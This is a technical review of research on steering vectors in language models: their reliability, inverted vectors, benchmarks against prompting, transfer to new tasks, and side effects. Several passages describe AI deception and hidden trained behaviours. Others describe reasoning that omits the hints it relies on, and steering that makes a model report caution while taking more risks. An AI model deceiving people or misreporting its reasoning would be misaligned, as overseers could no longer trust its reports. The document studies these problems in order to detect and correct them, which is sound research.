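A vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this for contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an AI assistant's views and personality. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question and coefficient, they computed

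m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the question's steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

Suppose the slope is 2 for half of the questions and −1 for the other half. The average is 0.5, so the vector appears to work, even though it shifts the model's answers the wrong way on half of the questions. In several real datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The slopes clustered around a single positive value for corrigibility but formed two separate clusters for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards.

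Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B in their training data, but the models were still easier to steer when the target answer was labeled B for corrigibility, or A for questions about being a language model. The words "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and very little in others. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't remove these biases, because they affect how far steering moves the answer, not what the model favored before steering.

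Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and steered with vectors made from other prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt usually stayed easy to steer under the changed prompts (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but steering was weaker on average. Vectors transferred slightly better between prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, which is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

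### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the training activations. They made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using 250 training examples for each, and tested each on 500 questions. Steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

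Changing the format of the training prompts made little difference to reliability. Seven formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a final answer, all strengthened the target behaviours on average, and none was clearly best. But the vectors differed a lot, with cosine similarities between formats ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 for the same behaviour. Sampling noise can't explain this, because with 200 or more training examples, repeated vectors from a single format had similarities above 0.99. The result supports the theoretical argument that a model can have many different vectors with similar effects.

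Two properties of the training activations did predict reliability. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each contrast pair. When the differences point in many directions, their average is a poor match for any one of them. In the toy example from earlier sections, the differences were (3, −1) and (3, 3), and the steering vector was their average, (3, 1). The similarities are 0.80 and 0.89, so the agreement is about 0.85.

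The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. The discriminability index measures this as

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average scores of the two groups and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. The positive toy examples score 13 and 9, and the negative ones 5 and −3, so d′ = 10/√10 ≈ 3.2. If both variances were 100, d′ would be only 1 and the groups would overlap heavily.

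Behaviours with high agreement and high d′ had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Researchers can calculate both measures before steering, so they make an easy first check. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that some behaviours are too nonlinear for a single shift to work. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Two groups can overlap along the mean difference even when another linear classifier separates them well, as Braun also illustrates, so a low d′ may only mean that the mean difference is the wrong direction. The results also come from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

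### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept very well but reliably suppress it when added. They made mean-difference vectors for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness in single attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They chose heads that separated a concept well, usually with an AUROC above 0.85, steered them at more than 40 strengths, and discarded the strengths that damaged the answers.

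All 15 combinations of model and concept had such inverted vectors. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet each increase in its coefficient lowered the average wealth-seeking score. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a vector worked on some inputs and failed on others. An inverted vector instead has a consistently wrong effect on average, so reversing its sign fixes it.

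A component whose activity indicates that something is present can reduce that thing when turned up. For example, a cooling system runs when a room is hot, but turning it up makes the room colder. An attention head could similarly respond to a concept by counteracting it, though Torop and colleagues don't establish that this happens.

They developed a test that identifies inverted vectors without generating any text. Adding a head's own vector always raises the concept's score in that head. The test measures what happens in later heads that also detect the concept:

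κ(α) = average change in the later head's score / standard deviation of its unsteered scores

where α is the steering coefficient. Suppose a later head's scores normally have a standard deviation of 2. If a coefficient of 1 lowers them by 1 on average and a coefficient of 2 lowers them by 2, κ is −0.5 and then −1, a slope of −0.5. The "spoof score" of a vector is the average of these slopes over the later heads. A negative spoof score suggests that the vector is inverted, because the later heads respond as if the concept were absent.

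Torop and colleagues tried the test on 45 inverted and 45 ordinary vectors. The spoof score distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91, and the sign of the score alone classified 82% of the vectors correctly. The researchers chose these vectors for their strong effects, so weaker ones may be harder to classify.

Inverted vectors are a problem for inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues that selects the heads with the best probes and steers them all in the positive direction, because some of those heads may counteract the others. Torop and colleagues reversed every vector with a negative spoof score and compared the results with the original method in 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model. A language model scored the free-text answers. Reversing the vectors improved the results in 27 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

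The three exceptions were all in Qwen. In one, the original method raised the truthfulness score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the corrected version reached only 0.86. The spoof score is therefore a useful guide to the sign, but researchers still have to check the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction, which slightly lowered the odds of correct answers, may be a mild case of the same mismatch.

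### Directions that steer without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* found that steering with function vectors often worked even when the answer could not be read from the model's activations. This contradicted the paper's hypothesis that steering would fail when the answer was missing from the activations. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models. It looked for answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and shows which tokens that activation favours.

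An answer counted as readable if it was among the top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. The table shows how many of the 72 combinations of task and model fell into each group:

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

The gap was clearest for capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy but the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases. Steering worked best around layer 4, which left the model 28 layers to compute the answer.

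A probe might still detect what the vector does, because it could look for signs of the task, whereas the logit lens looks for the answer word. The comparison also used activations from unsteered runs, in which the models performed the tasks much worse. When the study applied the lens to steered runs, the answers stayed mostly unreadable in the Llama and Gemma models. In the chat version of Mistral, however, the share of readable answers about the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

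The same study shows why probes need controls too. A nonlinear probe put the right colour in its top ten at least 82% of the time, but an identical probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are few common colours to choose from. The high score alone is therefore not strong evidence that the activations contain the answer.

### The same directions as probes and as steering vectors

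*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used each direction both to detect a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and to steer the model towards it. The behaviours were deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation has high stakes. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best on new data and the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, the mean difference detected best, and a logistic-regression probe with learned attention weights steered best.

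The data may explain the reversal. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, so averaging activations over the whole reply weakened the signal. The best sycophancy detector read only the last token, but the researchers didn't try steering with it.

High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. One logistic-regression direction for deception had an AUROC above 0.95 on a small test set, yet adding it made the model less likely to call an honest transcript deceptive. The effect was small, but it resembles that of the inverted vectors.

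To measure steering, the researchers asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and computed J, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The size of the effect was

effect = (J_steered − J_without) / (J_with − J_without)

where J_without and J_with are averages for transcripts without and with the behaviour, and J_steered is the average for transcripts without it under steering. If these values are −0.8, 0.6 and −0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, so steering has moved the model's judgement halfway.

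They also had the steered model write a reply, which another language model rated from 1 to 10. On new conversations, the mean-difference vector for high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, more than the full distance, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. So a vector can change how a model judges a conversation without changing its replies much.

The sycophancy results show why a fluency check matters. With a coefficient of 1, the mean-difference vector raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42, but the coherence rating fell to 4.17. The same vector made the model less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ratings.

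### Logical validity and plausibility

Some experiments test whether a vector for one concept also changes judgements about another. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, even when the conclusion is false. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats.

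Models often confuse validity with plausibility. Without written reasoning, Qwen 2.5 32B recognised every valid argument that had a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It was also worse at rejecting invalid arguments when their conclusions were plausible, with 68% accuracy compared with 98% for implausible ones. The average of the two gaps is called the content effect. It was 0.348 for this model, where 0 would mean that plausibility has no influence.

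Bertolazzi and colleagues computed one vector from the model's judgements of validity and another from its judgements of whether single statements were true. In their two main models, the cosine similarity between these vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two control tasks was between −0.17 and 0.13. One control task was to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and the other was to decide which of two words names the broader category.

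In some late layers, steering with the plausibility vector reversed a large share of the model's validity judgements, and steering with the validity vector did the same to its judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the two vectors were more similar, with an increase of 0.1 in their cosine similarity corresponding to a rise of about 0.06 in the effect.

Both vectors may partly encode the approving word the model is about to give, because the researchers took the activations just before the model answered "valid" or "true" and sorted them by its answer. A vector for approving answers in general could then work in both tasks. The control tasks make it less likely that any two-way classification would give the same result, but their answers don't express approval in the same way.

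Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. At the best layer, this reduced Qwen's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 82%.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues built their vector from cases where a model judged validity correctly and cases where plausibility misled it. A positive coefficient should therefore have improved the model's reasoning. But without worked examples in the prompt, the best coefficient was negative for two of their eight models, and no coefficient helped two others.

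Changing the vector's sign shifted accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so the vector seems to have partly pushed the model towards one of the two answers. The researchers therefore chose the sign separately for each argument, based on a vote among the most similar training examples on whether it was valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, but the gain depends on the vote, which is a classifier that already estimates the right answer.

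### Vectors for rival ethical theories

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turned the rival-concept control into a formal test. They made one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. To make each vector, they subtracted activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction that defined the theory. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models discussed moral dilemmas, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer applied each theory. Their measure is

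specificity = a theory's score with its own vector − the same theory's score with the rival vector

averaged over the two theories. Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.3 to 0.5 and a random vector leaves it at 0.3. By the usual standard, the vector works. But if the utilitarian vector also raises the Kantian score to 0.5, the Kantian vector has no specificity, and its effect has nothing to do with Kant in particular.

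Xu and Sun chose 1/12 as the smallest useful specificity. In their main experiment, specificity was below this threshold in every model for all six combinations of extraction method and positive strength. The two vectors often produced identical answers. Putting the instructions in the prompt gave differences of 0.75 to 1, so the scores could distinguish the theories.

The reason is visible in the vectors. Any two vectors can be written as

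v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. The part d accounted for only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part pointed in a similar direction to the change produced by a general instruction to apply some ethical framework, so each vector mainly represented that request.

Steering along d alone, with d at its natural length, had about a tenth of the prompt's effect, no more than a random vector had. Stronger steering along d reached between a quarter and two-fifths of the prompt's effect before the quality of the answers fell too far, while a comparable random vector reached at most an eighth.

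Other vectors can pass the test. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, made in the same way, had much less in common. Each moved the text towards its own tone, and at twice their natural length both exceeded the 1/12 threshold in all three models.

The main experiment used fairly weak steering, at no more than half of the vectors' natural length. When Xu and Sun raised it to as much as twice that length, two pairs of ethical vectors passed the threshold in one model, but both vectors in each pair still moved the scores in the same direction. The study used only 32 test dilemmas, and its two scoring models agreed only weakly about how Kantian an answer was.

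An honesty vector built by contrasting honest with dishonest instructions avoids part of this problem, because whatever the two instructions share cancels out. It might still overlap with caution or formality, so researchers would need to test it against vectors for those concepts.

### Reported and actual risk-taking

A steering vector can also change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using nine methods of making a risk-taking vector. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as the models played two games, in which turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further can earn more reward but raises the risk of loss. They applied the same vectors while the models filled in a general personality questionnaire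 and one about risky activities.

The researchers compared every effect with those of eight random vectors and counted it only if it differed from their average by more than 3.5 standard deviations. The table gives median effects in these standard deviations:

| Source of the vector | Choices in the games | Questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
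| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests, but in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. These vectors made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Vectors from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may represent something like turning over more cards rather than a general taste for risk.

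The pattern stayed the same when the researchers varied the steering strength from 0.5 to 8. They could not assume this, because Hewitt gives examples of vectors that steer towards different tasks at different lengths.

Only the vectors from game instructions clearly affected both choices and questionnaire answers. But following an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" means choosing a large number as well as taking a risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such shortcuts, including task wording and large quantities, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%.

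The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each vector the components it shared with the other group, it kept between 92% and 102% of its effect. Combining one vector from each group moved choices and self-reports in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, choices and self-reports moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could be made to report more caution while it took more risks.

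This shows that steering can separate a model's self-reports from its behaviour, but the two may still match when nobody intervenes, because training might normally keep them aligned even though they depend on different directions. Still, asking a steered model whether it has become more honest would be a poor test of an honesty vector, because the vector might have changed only how the model describes itself.

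## Steering tests on new tasks and against prompting

A steering vector is useful only if it does something better than a sentence in the prompt can and still works on tasks unlike the texts used to make it. Researchers have tested the first requirement by comparing steering with prompting on shared benchmarks, and the second by making a vector in one setting and using it in another.

### AxBench

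In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and syntax errors in code, came from labels that other researchers had given to sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, most methods could train on 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not.

The steered model then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

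score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. Steering therefore scores badly if it is too weak or too strong. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept, then tested that strength on five others. They also used most of the vectors as probes to detect the concept in new texts.

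| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, three methods | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Classifier weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

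The prompting baseline placed a prompt, written by a language model for each concept, before the instruction. Prompting also gained most from a larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while ReFT-r1's fell slightly from 0.57 to 0.52. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), another team wrote its own prompts for the larger model and got almost the same score, 1.079.

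In AxBench, classifier weights were among the best detectors and the worst steering vectors. High detection scores on this benchmark are not very impressive, because a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914. Many of the labels describe particular words rather than abstract ideas, so the results are little guide to how well these methods would detect something like honesty.

The training data may also have disadvantaged the mean difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contain the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it, in answer to different instructions. The vector would therefore include any difference in style between the two models.

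### What a prompt does that a vector doesn't

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared activations under different prompts. Adding one vector explained more of a prompt's effect on the activations than any of the more complicated changes they considered. This helps explain why steering works, and the comparison also suggests one reason why prompting is hard to beat.

The single shift explained most in the early layers, where prompts changed the activations very little. The change grew with depth, and rotations and mixtures of entries accounted for more of it in the middle and later layers. A vector added late in the model would therefore leave out more of what a prompt does. This fits AxBench, where the mean difference scored about twice as high at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. That result could also occur because more layers act on a vector added earlier.

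Prompts also have the advantage of staying in the context, where the model can attend to them at every later token. A fixed vector shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, whether or not the concept belongs at that point in the sentence.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore trained steering to imitate prompting. Their method, PSR, learns a direction and a gate that sets the steering strength for each token based on that token's activation. In a later comparison, the version that steers all layers beats prompting on AxBench's own score.

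### Later results on the same concepts

Other researchers improved the results for sparse autoencoders by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) picked features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them, and nearly tripled the AxBench score in the larger Gemma. Tripling the original layer 20 score of 0.191 would give about 0.57, a little over half of prompting's 1.075. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name the features, and came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights and that had itself scored well below prompting.

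In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues asked whether the newer methods still look better when side effects count. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on AxBench's 500 concepts. For each training pair, they had a single model answer the same instruction with and without the concept, so the two answers did not differ in authorship. They then measured how much each method damaged fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and other abilities, put eleven such measures on a common scale, and averaged them.

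No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. In the larger Gemma, the all-layer version of PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average increase of 0.12 on the side-effect scale. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. Raising the steering coefficient can produce a stronger effect than the prompt gives, and a prompt has no comparable setting. The side-effect average weights all eleven measures equally, and some steering methods beat prompting on individual abilities.

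Vectors trained by gradient descent generally had a better trade-off than those computed directly from activations. The mean difference needed far less data, and a few examples were enough for much of its full effect.

### New languages and new prompt formats

Yang and colleagues also tested methods fitted to the English data on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without changing the steering strength. The table shows how much three methods changed the smaller Gemma's score, in points out of 2, compared with the unsteered model in the same language.

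| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The mean-difference vector added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much. A transfer test that measured only the concept would not have detected this larger drop in relevance.

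*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors at one fixed strength on eight behaviours, since people who deploy a vector are unlikely to retune it for every prompt. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, contrastive activation addition raised the smaller Llama 2 chat model's score from 0.59 to 0.78. When the prompt began with a role for the model to play, the steered model scored only 0.67. Steering with principal component analysis lowered the same model's score even on the original prompts.

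### Vectors that make a model admit to using a hint

Models that reason in writing sometimes follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, which makes their reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors to make models mention the hint, then tested the vectors on other hints and questions.

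The tests used multiple-choice questions with an added hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), BBH (varied reasoning problems) and MMLU. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a clue about the grading, or a tip from an unethical source. The basic vector was the mean difference in activations between reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that didn't.

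Steering made some answers mention the hint and others stop mentioning it, so the researchers subtracted the second share from the first. The professor's opinion gave these results in Gemma 3 12B:

| Dataset | Started mentioning the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 |

Steering did almost as well on GPQA as on MMLU if one counts only the answers that improved, but less well once the answers that got worse are included. In the two smaller models tested, steering had no reliable effect.

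#### Where the vectors transferred

Vectors made from one hint or dataset generally worked about as well on a new one as vectors made for it. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors from all three datasets worked well on MMLU, but none worked nearly as well on GPQA. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors made from BBH or MMLU had little effect on their own datasets but a small positive effect on GPQA.

The test setting therefore mattered much more than the training setting. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of a vector made for the test dataset, but at only 0.22 with its effect on its own dataset. The 0.97 is too high because both effects were measured on the same questions against the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, that correlation fell to 0.75. For transfer between hints, the corresponding correlation fell to 0.41,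 though smaller samples also lower such correlations.

The researchers chose the layer for each setting based on how well a probe worked at that layer, so differences between datasets may be partly due to the different layers.

#### Why similar vectors did not predict transfer

Cosine similarity between vectors did not predict transfer, which suggests that transfer does not depend on the vectors pointing the same way. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector from BBH was nearly at right angles to the one from MMLU (cosine similarity 0.04), yet it worked on MMLU. Vectors trained by gradient descent had similar effects to the mean-difference vectors for the same hint on GPQA, although their cosine similarity was at most 0.04 in absolute value.

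Steering hardly changed how often Gemma 3 4B mentioned a hint, even though the vectors made from written templates for the four hints had an average similarity of 0.88 when computed at the same layer.

Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on later layers, as the theory of steering predicts. The similarity between two vectors also doesn't indicate how easily a model changes its behaviour on the new questions, which mattered most here.

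#### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

If a vector raised the number of admissions only by drawing the model's attention to the hint, the model should also follow the hint more often. On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the hinted answer 32% of the time without steering and 35% with it. Among those answers, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%, so steering made the written reasoning more informative.

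On GPQA, the same share fell only from 39% to 37%. Most of the gain there came from answers that had not followed the hint, and mentioning a hint that did not affect the answer doesn't make the reasoning more faithful. Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU by seven percentage points. One language model supplied all the labels, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings.

### Writing style on new tasks and in combination

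Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or frequent rhetorical questions. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They derived the vectors from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", written with and without each trait.

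On the same kind of question, steering worked best for traits that affect a whole text, such as bullet points and a formal tone. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the vector pushes every token equally.

Many traits became weaker when the models wrote summaries or emails, especially summaries. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so adding a style to them may be less natural for a model. Addressing the reader as "you" transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because the two settings used different judges and scales.

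Combining traits caused a larger problem. The table gives scores out of 100 for two traits at once on the original kind of question. The researchers treated coherence below 75 as a sign of repetitive or confused text.

| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
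| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Scaled to equal length, then averaged, at layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Even with the last method, the traits scored 20 to 23 points lower together than alone. On summaries and emails with four traits at once, most methods produced the traits weakly or not at all.

Averaging keeps the text coherent partly because it weakens each vector. The method adds

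α · (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ / ‖vⱼ‖

where n is the number of traits and α is the overall strength. If the vectors are at right angles, each trait gets a push of α/n. In Qwen, α was 58, so each of two traits would get 29 and each of four only 14.5. Raising α would restore the traits but put coherence at risk again, so it may need retuning whenever the number of traits changes.

Subbiah and colleagues warn that the same vectors may also be unreliable as monitors. A vector used to look for a trait in training data or user messages might work well only on text similar to the texts that produced it. This concern is reasonable, but their experiments did not measure it because they tested steering, not detection. Truth probes often fail in this way on new kinds of statements.

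### One honesty direction and several kinds of dishonesty

A July 2026 experiment with an honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B produced the most encouraging transfer results. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, ran the model on each with a benign and a malicious system prompt, and fitted logistic regression to its activations at layer 26 of 80. They attribute these results to careful training data and a search over all the layers.

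They used the direction in three ways. The usual way adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens that score on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. The target method moves these tokens to a fixed honest score, while the mirror method moves each one further the farther it is from the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is 0 and the target is 4. A token scoring −0.5 moves to 4 under the target method, but mirroring it exactly across the boundary would move it only to 0.5.

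| Source of dishonesty | Measure | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure or instruction to lie (MASK) | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Playing the impostor in the game Among Us | Games won by the other side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on risky financial advice | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Steering with the direction also helped an investigating agent find 83% to 91% of the behaviours that other models had been trained to hide, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. For these models and the one trained on financial advice, the direction came from the original Llama and still worked after fine-tuning.

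Honesty was easier to restore than good behaviour in general. Training on risky financial advice had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and honesty steering lowered it only to 20.8–24.2%.

Steering made answers to ordinary instructions worse, and how much worse depended heavily on the method. A judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's about 9% of the time with the target method, the same as with a fixed vector, and about 42% of the time with the mirror method. A rate of 50% would mean no loss. Llama's activations on ordinary tasks were often near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the target method made large changes to tokens that didn't need them.

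This makes the game results harder to interpret, because an impostor can also lose by playing badly, and the target method clearly damaged Llama's ability to answer instructions. The mirror method's 80% is better evidence that honesty itself changed the outcome. The experiment also compared steering mainly with no steering, so it doesn't show whether a plain instruction to be honest would have worked as well.

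### Side effects on other behaviours

Tests of fluency and general ability can miss changes in behaviour that matter for safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models towards or away from harmful answers, hallucination and bias, then tested them on 17 datasets covering these and other behaviours. They measured the side effects, which they call entanglement, as

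entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over the datasets outside the area they were steering. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If three scores change by +6, −6 and 0 percentage points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 4.9. The measure counts improvements as side effects too, because it records how far behaviour moved and not whether it got worse.

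Steering had some of its largest effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, and on moral and political judgements. Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in all cases, so a researcher who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have concluded that steering was nearly harmless.

Side effects could also differ between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

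Siu and colleagues normally rejected candidate vectors that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on inputs that resembled the target problem reduced the side effects, but not reliably. When they steered Llama against hallucination in this way, it became more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. The method also worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias are too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold.

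A March 2026 audit by Yuxiao Li and colleagues, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that ordinary steering vectors can disturb a model's refusals. Anyone who steers a model for an unrelated purpose, such as tone, therefore needs to repeat its safety tests with the vector applied.

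## Tests on other models and other architectures

Researchers can test a steering vector or a probe on a second model in two ways. They can record the second model's activations and compute a new vector from them, which works if that model also represents the concept along some direction. Or they can reuse the first model's vector, which also requires a translation between the two models, because corresponding entries in their activations don't share a meaning, and the number of entries may differ.

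Most replications compare one transformer with another. For example, Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models. Repeating an experiment on a model with a different architecture is a more demanding test.

### Recurrent models

A transformer's attention can use every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent model instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of the same size. They have a residual stream, so contrastive activation addition can be applied to them unchanged.

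Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, used that method to steer Mamba and RWKV on the seven behaviours from the Llama 2 experiments. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data, and RWKV with the smaller Llama 2 chat model.

Steering worked in the recurrent models, but its effects were somewhat weaker than in the transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but more consistently as the coefficient changed. Mamba and BTLM make the fairer comparison, because Llama and RWKV also differ in their training data. All these figures use the best layer for each coefficient, so they overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

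Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information about earlier text has to pass through the state. So they also computed mean differences between states and added them to the state. This changed behaviour too, but steering the state and the residual stream together worked only slightly better than steering one of them, perhaps because adding a vector to the residual stream already changes the state. In one example, they made a state vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it once, just before RWKV's response. The model then wrote its dog story in French.

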